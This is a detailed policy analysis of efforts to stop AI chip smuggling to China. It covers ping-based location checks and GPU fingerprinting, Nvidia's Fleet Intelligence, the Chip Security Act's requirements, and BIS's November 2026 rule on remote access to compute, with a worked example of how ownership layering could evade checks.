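Locating a chip by signal timing assumes that only the chip can sign responses with its key. If a smuggler copied the key onto a cheap computer in Singapore, that computer could answer every challenge within a few milliseconds while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The check would then do harm by giving the smuggler false evidence of compliance.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, explain why this is a realistic concern. The key on an Nvidia chip belongs to a set of security features that Nvidia did not design to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the hardware, which any buyer has. Extracting a key requires specialised laboratory equipment, and each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip unless they found a shortcut. A small trader is therefore unlikely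 to copy keys on a large scale, though a state with good laboratories would have a better chance.

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead, since no two chips are manufactured exactly alike. Their program makes many parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip. Before a sale, the manufacturer would run the program with many different starting numbers and store the results. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those numbers and compare its result with the stored one. As with signatures, each check needs a different number so that the owner cannot replay an old result.

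A test of the program covered 24 H200 chips, with ten runs per chip for each of two starting numbers, or 480 runs in all. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. The result is promising, but the test was small. Nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or heats up, or whether they can distinguish a million chips.

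The program is also too slow, for now, to replace the key in a timing check, though it can help to identify a chip. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and the timing check has to allow for that in the reply time. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to get from Singapore to Shenzhen and back.

Even without an attack, the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, as Avellar notes, because a chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected to a network. A ping check would have received no valid replies from the dummy servers alleged in the Company-1 case, but it would also have received none from genuine servers waiting in boxes for a data centre to open. If a rule required owners to connect their chips by a fixed date, a failure to reply after that date would at least be a reason to visit.

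### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's October 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compares ping checks with the alternatives. Feldgoise summarised it in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner. The study covers physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning such as GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping checks.

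The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but civilian signals are unencrypted, and IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers faked them with about $200 worth of equipment. GPS also works poorly inside a building full of metal racks. Network-based estimates rely on internet addresses and similar clues, which an owner can disguise. In a video inspection, the owner controls what is in front of the camera, and Avellar warns that AI could now generate a convincing live feed of a data centre. An auditor can make faking a video harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

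Mail-in inspections are more contentious. Avellar proposes that BIS pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The paper rates the method's effectiveness as high, like that of physical inspections and ping checks, but CSET rejected it as insufficiently secure. The burden on owners would be small. In one fleet of 1,056 chips, operators already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. But embassy staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, the kind of deception alleged in the Company-1 case. A smuggler might also retrieve one chip in time, since Singapore is only a few hours' flight from Shenzhen. Retrieving hundreds at once would be much harder, so the method would work better with large samples.

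CSET compared the two methods that passed, inspections and ping checks, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, it modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips the method would be expected to find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any scenario.

The cost structure helps to explain this. Avellar puts the software at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The 2024 IAPS paper gave a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years. Even at the top of Avellar's range, a network that covered a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip per year, for chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Adding another chip costs almost nothing, while inspectors have to visit every site regularly.

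Running millions of scenarios protects against a wrong guess about anything that varies between them, such as the price of a visit, but not against a mistaken assumption that they all share. Smugglers have not yet faced compulsory ping checks, so any modeller has to guess how many would find a way around them, and Feldgoise says that the amount of smuggling the checks would deter is "unknowable". Counting detected chips per dollar also treats all detections as equal, although finding a replica inside a server is much better evidence than a slow reply to a landmark's ping. CSET accordingly recommends keeping inspections as a supplement, particularly to follow up on suspicious results, and says that ping checks have serious limitations.

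### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to a working system is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data centres that use Nvidia chips. Nvidia first described it in 2025 as an optional way to reduce breakdowns and save power. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia gave no start date.

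The customer installs a small program on each server. The program sends Nvidia readings of power use, temperature, workload and errors, but it cannot change anything on the machine. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can see what it collects. For attestation, the chip signs measurements of its own software and settings. An Nvidia server compares these with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

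Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that the software also estimates location from how long messages take to travel between customers' machines and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's technical introduction to the service does not mention timing. In the November announcement, Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Customers can therefore show BIS a location estimate, but BIS would still need to know how Nvidia produced it and how often such estimates are wrong.

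Coverage is also limited. Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly bought. Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can send readings but not signed proof of identity through this service. The limit seems to be in the service, not the chips, because Avellar reports that developers have already built a rudimentary ping check for the H100. Many of the chips in the smuggling cases so far belong to older generations, so a requirement that covered only newer generations would miss a large existing stock.

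### Objections and replies

Many objections to location checks concern trust. Nvidia has insisted that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the company sees tracking and back doors as the same problem, because either could make foreign customers distrust its products and buy elsewhere. The Chinese government also opposes location checks.

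Supporters reply that a ping check does not need a back door. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, contrasts it with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for police to read private messages. The supporters are right on this narrow technical point, because signing a random number does not let anyone read or control anything. But some of them also want more than a ping check. IAPS and the design note both discuss chips that would slow down or stop working if they failed to prove their location, and a foreign customer could reasonably call that a kill switch. A law that ruled out remote shutdown would address this worry better than an explanation of how the timing works.

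The privacy objection has a similar answer, because a landmark can estimate roughly where a chip is but can't detect what it is computing. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that the method could confirm a location without sending any other data. CAIS Action Fund says that under the bill, companies would keep the location records and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Fleet Intelligence collects much more data than a ping check needs, including how heavily each chip is used. A cloud company might accept the timing check but not want Nvidia, which also supplies its competitors, to know how busy its chips are.

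Critics also argue, in Tech Policy Press, that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers within complicated and often opaque infrastructure. Transformer reported that industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before it legislated. The H100 prototype and the chips already enrolled in Fleet Intelligence show that large numbers of chips can report from the field, but not how often an honest data centre would fail a check or a dishonest one would pass. A review would need to produce both figures. A trial could measure them by having some participants run their chips normally while a second group, working for the government, tried to hide theirs.

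The Tech Policy Press article also objects that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. That is correct, and better timing cannot fix it. The design note acknowledges that the method cannot detect remote use of chips in permitted countries. Supporters can fairly answer that knowing the location is still valuable. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says that BIS currently has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export.

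### How many flags would be right

Suppose a ping system covers 1,000,000 exported chips, and smugglers have diverted 2% of them. The system flags 80% of the diverted chips and mistakenly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they are fairly favorable to the method.

| | Chips | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| Not diverted | 980,000 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 25,800 |

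Of the 25,800 flags, 16,000 are correct and 38% are false. The system wrongly flags only 1% of chips that have not been diverted, but there are 49 of these for every diverted chip, so the false flags add up. It also misses 4,000 diverted chips.

The proportion of correct flags depends on the amount of smuggling. In a country where smugglers have diverted only 0.2% of the chips, the same system would produce 1,600 correct flags and 9,980 false ones, so only 14% would be correct. The same reading would be much stronger evidence against a company in a smuggling hub than against one in Norway. If officials treated every flag alike, most of the companies they accused in low-risk countries would be innocent.

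The false alarm rate matters even more, and it depends on whether the limit is strict or calibrated. If the strict limit made half of the honest chips fail, as the early IAPS experiment suggested it might, and officials flagged every failure, there would be 490,000 false alarms. Even if the system caught all 20,000 diverted chips, fewer than 4% of the flagged chips would be diverted ones. A verifier could reduce false alarms by loosening the limit, but that would make it easier for a smuggler with a fast private line to pass.

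Repeating the test helps with some errors. The design note recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious readings persist. If each error were pure chance, a second test would cut the 9,800 false flags to 98 while keeping 12,800 of the correct ones, and more than 99% of the remaining flags would be right. But many errors would recur. For example, a data centre whose internet provider sends its traffic through another country will look distant every day, so it will fail the second test too. Officials would learn more from a landmark closer to the data centre, or from the provider's own routing records, than from another hundred pings along the same route.

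False flags would also come in groups, since the chips in one building share a connection. The 9,800 chips might belong to three or four data centres with odd network routes, which an investigator could clear with a few telephone calls and a visit. At 100 eight-chip servers a day, a team of inspectors would need 1,250 working days to test all one million chips, but only about 32 to test the flagged ones if they were all close together. If the team found an empty rack at a flagged server's recorded address, it would have evidence that a court could use, and the owner would have to explain where the server had gone.

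## The Chip Security Act: a legal duty set before the technical standard

Location checks are still voluntary for most owners of AI chips outside the United States. The Chip Security Act would give the US Secretary of Commerce a year to require that every advanced AI chip sent abroad come with a reliable way to check whether anyone has diverted it to a country such as China. Congress would set this duty and deadline before Commerce decided what counts as proof.

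By 9 December 2026 the House had put the Chip Security Act into its final version of the annual defence policy bill, and Congress was on track to pass the package within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the package still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers. It would then need the President's signature.

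### The bill's path through Congress

Eight House members from both parties introduced the act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored it. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. One co-sponsor, the Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist Bill Foster, had told Reuters shortly before the bill's introduction that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill did not require this, but it told Commerce to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function.

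Two months later a marked-up version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year, dropped that study, and added a list of acceptable mechanisms and a clause about kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reported. Prosecutors had announced the Super Micro charges the same month.

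Supporters then tried to attach the act to the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Nvidia had defeated a similar attempt in 2025, when it led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove the GAIN AI Act. Its position was weaker a year later. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. The Business Times reports that criticism of Huang helped win lawmakers over, although the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had approved the bills before the public hearing.

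Two other measures are in the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-calibre chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) deals with chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands. The Chinese government denounced the plan to add all three to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

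### What the act would require

The most complete of the later versions is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered on 28 June for inclusion in the defence bill. Negotiators may have changed the wording before December, so the enacted terms could differ.

The amendment covers chips that BIS already controls as advanced AI hardware, and the servers that contain them, if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes central processors, network switches and anything inside the United States. The duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore probably not apply to chips that foreign customers already own, such as Megaspeed's, until someone resold them or sent them to another country.

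A "chip security mechanism" can take several forms:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place the buyer declared;
- periodic written confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps them under its continuous control or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

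The written confirmations, which the amendment calls "attestations", are statements by a company and do not require a signed message from the chip. Commerce would choose which methods on the list companies must use, although CAIS Action Fund presents the choice as the companies' own. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could require audits for a data centre that has no internet connection and so cannot answer a ping.

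The method Commerce picks will have to establish less than the original bill required. The 2025 bill would have made companies report any chip that was away from the location on its licence application or had gone to a different user. The 2026 versions focus on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other that Commerce adds. Moving chips from Singapore to Thailand without permission would have triggered a report under the original bill but would not count as diversion under the amendment's main duty. Ping checks suit this narrower test because they can rule out China much more easily than they can confirm an address, but ruling out a country does not establish who is using the chip.

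In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) found the March committee text weaker than the original in several places. The June amendment weakened it further.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main duty | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, but only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
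| Reports to BIS | Compulsory, on credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | Compulsory, when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may require them, on the same trigger as in March |
| Better mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

If the President signed the June version on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a study of the available mechanisms by 29 July 2027 and publish a draft rule by 27 September. The final rule and the duty would both be due by 31 December 2027. If Commerce used all its time, exporters would have about three months to prepare from the draft and would see the binding text only on the day they had to comply. Improved mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another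 two to require them. Rehman considers these periods far too long given how fast AI is developing, and wants the public to press Commerce to finish early.

### Reporting a failed check

The change in what triggers a report matters more than the change in deadlines. Under the 2025 wording, a company had to tell BIS only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong, which gave companies a reason not to look very hard. Under the 2026 wording, a company must report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. A chip that never responds would trigger a report, so the rule could catch a warehouse full of replicas that the earlier wording might have missed.

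It would also apply to many honest owners, because ping checks often fail for innocent reasons. The amendment reduces this problem by allowing a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due. CAIS Action Fund gave an assurance that companies would contact the authorities only with credible evidence of diversion or tampering, which fits the 2025 wording but not the 2026 trigger.

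The June amendment makes all of this optional, since the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement. If Commerce left it out, a seller could know that certain chips had failed every check for six months and have no new duty to tell anyone. BIS could still demand the information, because the amendment lets it keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user and require companies to supply the details. But BIS would have to know what to ask for, and it doesn't have to keep the register. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory, partly because it would help verify a future treaty.

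### The clause on kill switches

The Chip Security Act provides that nothing in the amendment may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a set area. Commerce would therefore have no duty under the act to require kill switches. This is weaker than CAIS Action Fund's claim that the act "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. Another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers, and no clause stops a manufacturer from adding a kill switch voluntarily, so the act would not give foreign customers a legal guarantee against remote shutdown.

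Such a customer might also worry about later legislation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. Supporters can fairly reply that Congress would have to pass that bill separately, and that lawmakers removed the most similar provision from the Chip Security Act in July 2025.

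A similar clause says the act does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that require physical changes to chips, so manufacturers would not have to redesign them and older chips could qualify through a software update. The first rule would therefore probably depend on the security keys in existing chips, which Nvidia did not design to withstand attacks by a well-equipped owner.

### Whether the technology is ready

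The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia was more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's summary, he told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives never put anything in writing, but that they reacted to talk of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

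Foster is a co-sponsor recalling unrecorded conversations, so his account alone is modest evidence. It agrees with a statement that CAIS Action Fund attributes to Nvidia, that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds also supports his account.

But "feasible" might mean more than that Nvidia can build a location check. The H100 prototype makes it hard to call the method itself infeasible, but it is fair to call it untested while its error rates remain unknown. Foster's account gives no information about those rates.

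Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act takes effect. CAIS Action Fund rightly calls this demand a Catch-22, since the associations oppose the deployment that would produce the evidence. But the June amendment allows requirements to vary by region, so Commerce could start with two or three countries where the risk of diversion is high and measure the failures there before extending the rule.

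Chipmakers profit from a sale wherever the chip ends up, which is a reason to give their warnings less weight. Companies that sell location checks or audits would gain customers from a mandate, so their endorsements would be weak evidence that the methods work.

The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), leaves out the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because the law on mandates does not count new licence conditions. It found that the committee version would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold for a significant mandate. That finding covers only companies that need no licence but would have to give Commerce information.

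### Preparing for a "periodic" inspection

Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that the act calls for "periodic" audits when it should call for random ones. Owners who know when auditors are coming can hide evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced or short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones. The replicas allegedly set out for auditors in the Company-1 case support the objection.

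Surprise visits would not have solved the whole problem, because a smuggler who permanently keeps labelled replicas in a warehouse is always ready for one. Short notice helps against tricks that take time, such as changing labels, borrowing real servers from another site or bringing chips back from China. A good audit rule would require short notice and, to expose replicas, an electronic test of servers that the auditor picks at random.

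Commerce could write such a rule, because audits can be periodic without being predictable. But it could also write a much worse one, because the amendment does not specify how much notice an owner gets, how many servers an auditor must test, or whether counting labels is enough. "Inventories" could even mean that the owner counts its own stock.

The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee version to add work for ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would be writing regulations, processing licences, looking for unlicensed exporters and preparing reports to Congress. That would leave little time to visit data centres, so companies or private auditors would probably make most of the audit visits. Letting owners choose their own auditors would invite more of the "friendly" auditing alleged in the Super Micro case.

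### If no method is ready by the deadline

Setting the duty first is defensible here because some methods already exist and a deadline gives companies a reason to finish developing the others. Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds while Congress was negotiating the bill. The prospect of a law may have encouraged that requirement, although the Megaspeed investigation also gave Nvidia reason to act.

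The weakness is that Congress has fixed the date much more firmly than the quality of the evidence. The amendment requires "reliable verification" but neither limits false alarms or misses nor requires Commerce to do so. The study due after 210 days must recommend mechanisms that would "effectively detect diversion" at a reasonable cost. An estimate of what it would cost smugglers to defeat such methods on a large scale comes only with the assessment of improvements, which is due after two years, so exporters could be a year into compliance before Congress saw it.

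Commerce could meet its deadline without working ping checks by requiring a yearly audit, which would satisfy the act even if the auditors only counted stickers. Commerce is therefore more likely to issue a rule on time that detects very few violations than to miss the deadline.

Commerce could also require very little. Its rule may use only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Exporters would therefore not have to invent new ones, but opponents could argue that ping checks don't qualify, since the industry association has already expressed doubts about feasibility in writing. A method that became practical six months after enactment would have to wait for the later round of improvements. The June amendment also ties the duty to Commerce's recommendations, so the duty would be narrow if its study recommended little.

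Commerce could use the amendment's waiver if the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if Commerce's other powers had failed to deal with a large supply of uncovered foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A method's failure to work would not alone meet those conditions.

If Commerce missed the deadline altogether, the amendment would not penalise the department or halt exports, which would continue under the existing licence rules. Outsiders would find it hard to sue, because the amendment carries over provisions of the Export Control Reform Act that shield BIS's decisions from most judicial review. Congress could hold hearings or withhold money, but only if members noticed the failure and cared about it. BIS left the AI diffusion rule in place for eighteen months without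 enforcing it, and a duty to verify chips could also go unenforced.

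## The November 2026 remote access rule: checking who rents compute

Even a perfect location check would not stop a Chinese company from renting advanced chips in Malaysia, because the chips would stay at their declared address. A developer in Hangzhou needs only an account, a password and a fast connection to upload its code and data, train the model on the chips in Malaysia, and download the finished weights.

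Renting out remote access to compute was generally lawful for years. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 placing cloud computing capacity outside its export rules, and took the same view in 2014. An export meant sending someone goods, software or technology, and a customer who runs a job on a distant machine receives none of these from the machine's owner. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 keeps part of that view but narrows it considerably. Exporters and data centres now have to establish who is renting, mostly with documents.

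### Which rentals need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted what exported chips may be used for, rather than redefining renting as an export. Under its rule, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre that will provide significant compute, directly or indirectly, "to or for" companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The embargoed countries include China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. BIS reviews applications case by case.

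Because the control attaches to exported chips, it seems not to reach a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, which nobody has exported.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" compute as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers, would reach the threshold, as would about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

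TPP measures speed but doesn't account for how long the chips are rented. A customer who rents 700 H200s for a year stays below the threshold, yet gets more than two and a half times as much computing as one who rents 7,000 for two weeks.

Operators must add up the TPP of "linked" data centres, which are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. On the firm's description of the rule, a Chinese developer could also rent 700 H200s from each of five unconnected companies, 3,500 in total, without any of the five reaching the threshold. Training one large model across separate sites is slow, but a finished model can easily be run for users from several sites. None of the five companies would see the other four contracts, so only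 BIS could find the total, by collecting all five.

Whether rented compute exceeds the threshold also depends on whose compute an operator adds together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to compute for "companies" and in another to compute for "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H200s from the same data centre, none comes near the threshold alone, but together they exceed it.

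The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list. BIS will therefore be able to check a buyer like Megaspeed before the chips leave.

Chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country requirement if the exporter reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip its own site in Malaysia without a licence, but it would still need one if it knew the site would rent significant compute to a Chinese developer. The reports would help BIS check for such rentals only if they covered the site's customers as well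 as its chips.

### What an exporter has to ask

"Knowledge" in BIS's regulations includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them, so a server manufacturer cannot protect itself by not asking questions. BIS also says that exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the embargoed countries or Macau.

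Before shipping to a data centre in Malaysia, a careful exporter would ask who will operate the machines, whether the operator or its resellers serve companies from those countries, how much compute each customer will get, and whether the site is linked to others. It would then check the answers against what it can see. A new operator that orders 2,000 chips and will not name a customer deserves more questions than an established one.

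The test depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. If the data centre takes on a large Chinese customer a year later, the exporter may have done nothing wrong, but the data centre's owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign server does not avoid the rule. Foreign products with little American content are normally exempt from US export rules, but Morrison Foerster note that the exemption does not cover anyone who knows of a prohibited use.

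An exporter that asked sensible questions and received convincing lies may be innocent while the Chinese developer gets its compute anyway.

### Checking one customer

Suppose Lantern, an invented AI developer headquartered in Hangzhou, wants to use 1,200 H200s. It owns a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns Pebble, a company in Singapore. Pebble rents 600 chips directly from a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor and another 600 at the same site through a reseller in Jakarta. Together the chips total about 19 million TPP, well above the threshold, but each contract is for only 9.5 million.

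The data centre would start with a know-your-customer check, which looks at who a customer is and who owns it. It can ask Pebble for its certificate of incorporation, directors' passports and bank details, and compare them with Singapore's company register. These would all be genuine, because Pebble is a real company. They identify who signed the contract but not who logs in, and Pebble could give its passwords to engineers in Hangzhou. The data centre's login records list internet addresses, which the engineers can disguise by routing their connection through Singapore. Even an undisguised Hangzhou address would prove little, since a European customer might employ people there.

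Ownership takes longer to trace. The Singapore register names the Cayman company as Pebble's shareholder. The Cayman company's own shareholders are listed in a register that the public cannot normally inspect, so the data centre has to ask Pebble for a copy. Lantern could supply a forgery, or have a Singaporean hold the shares on its behalf. Lantern's audited accounts would be better evidence because a parent company usually lists its main subsidiaries there, but the data centre would only think to read them if it already suspected Lantern.

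Honest customers can also be hard to classify. A Chinese fund's 30% stake in a Singaporean start-up would show up in an inquiry into "direct or indirect" ownership, but would not normally make the fund the start-up's parent. If a developer moves its head office from Beijing to Singapore but leaves most of its engineers in Beijing, someone has to decide where its headquarters really is. American banks have long had a fixed ownership threshold, and must identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer.

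Compliance staff may soon have to apply a second ownership test. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a separate rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company does not automatically come under the same restrictions. A data centre that finds a customer's parent on the Entity List could therefore still have to work out separately whether the remote access rule applies.

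Billing meters are the best record of volume, since customers complain about errors. But they usually count hours of use, which the data centre has to convert into TPP. A customer who rents 500 H200s for 27 days of a month and 2,000 for the other three averages 650, or 10.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but peaks at 31.6 million. The data centre needs to know whether to use the average, the peak or the capacity the customer has reserved. In Lantern's case, accurate meters would still mislead, because they would show two customers with 600 chips each.

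To connect the two contracts, the data centre needs the reseller's customer list and invoices. The reseller has a legitimate reason to refuse, since the data centre could use the list to take its customers. An outside auditor could read the list in confidence and tell the data centre only how much compute goes to companies the rule covers. This would work if the reseller kept honest records and had checked Pebble's ownership itself, but not if it left Pebble off the list.

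Lantern could also avoid renting by paying an Indonesian contractor to train a model to its specification and send it the weights. The words "to or for" appear to cover this. But the contractor's ownership papers would raise no concerns, and only its contract with Lantern or the payments from Hangzhou would reveal the arrangement.

Real arrangements can have as many layers. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL (cited in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The report does not in itself suggest a violation, but it shows how evidence can be divided between companies. A building's owner may have only a lease and an electricity meter, while the company that runs the chips has the customer contract. BIS says that the owner,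 the operator or another party making the transfer must get the licence, so each may expect another to do the checks.

Even after a correct identification, Lantern could claim the rule's exemption for recommender systems if it also ran an online shop.

### Early reactions and effects

The rule pleased members of Congress who had wanted tighter controls. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. Industry lawyers were more critical. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable" and suggested that companies comment on the threshold and on how to add up compute across sites. The firm advises companies that the rule burdens, but its objection about past rentals has some force,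 given BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS officials will now have to explain to data centres a rule they did not write.

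Chinese developers appear to depend heavily on rented compute. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says the rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation threaten methods these developers have long relied on. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, people familiar with the matter told Reuters in the report carried by The Business Times. Z.AI had hoped to finish its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026. One of the sources said the rule could delay the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later, although safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model.

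These are forecasts from unnamed people, made within about a week of the rule taking effect. The Moonshot forecast also assumes a total loss of access, but the rule permits rentals below the threshold and BIS can license larger ones. Developers may also adapt. In late November, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which the company says matches models about three or four times as large.

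The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but new supply could also have caused it. If data centres are turning Chinese customers away, the rule is already affecting those who rent openly, without anyone having to detect a violation. But a customer like Lantern, which the data centre believes to be Singaporean, would have no reason to leave.

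### Three days' notice

BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. Shipments already on their way could qualify for another 30 days. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule took effect before the public could comment, and Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this kind of rule for emergencies.

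Moving quickly had an advantage, because with several months' warning Chinese developers could have signed long contracts and data centres could have stocked up on chips. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already reported that the rule was coming, and officials could have used the long wait to decide what customer evidence they would accept.

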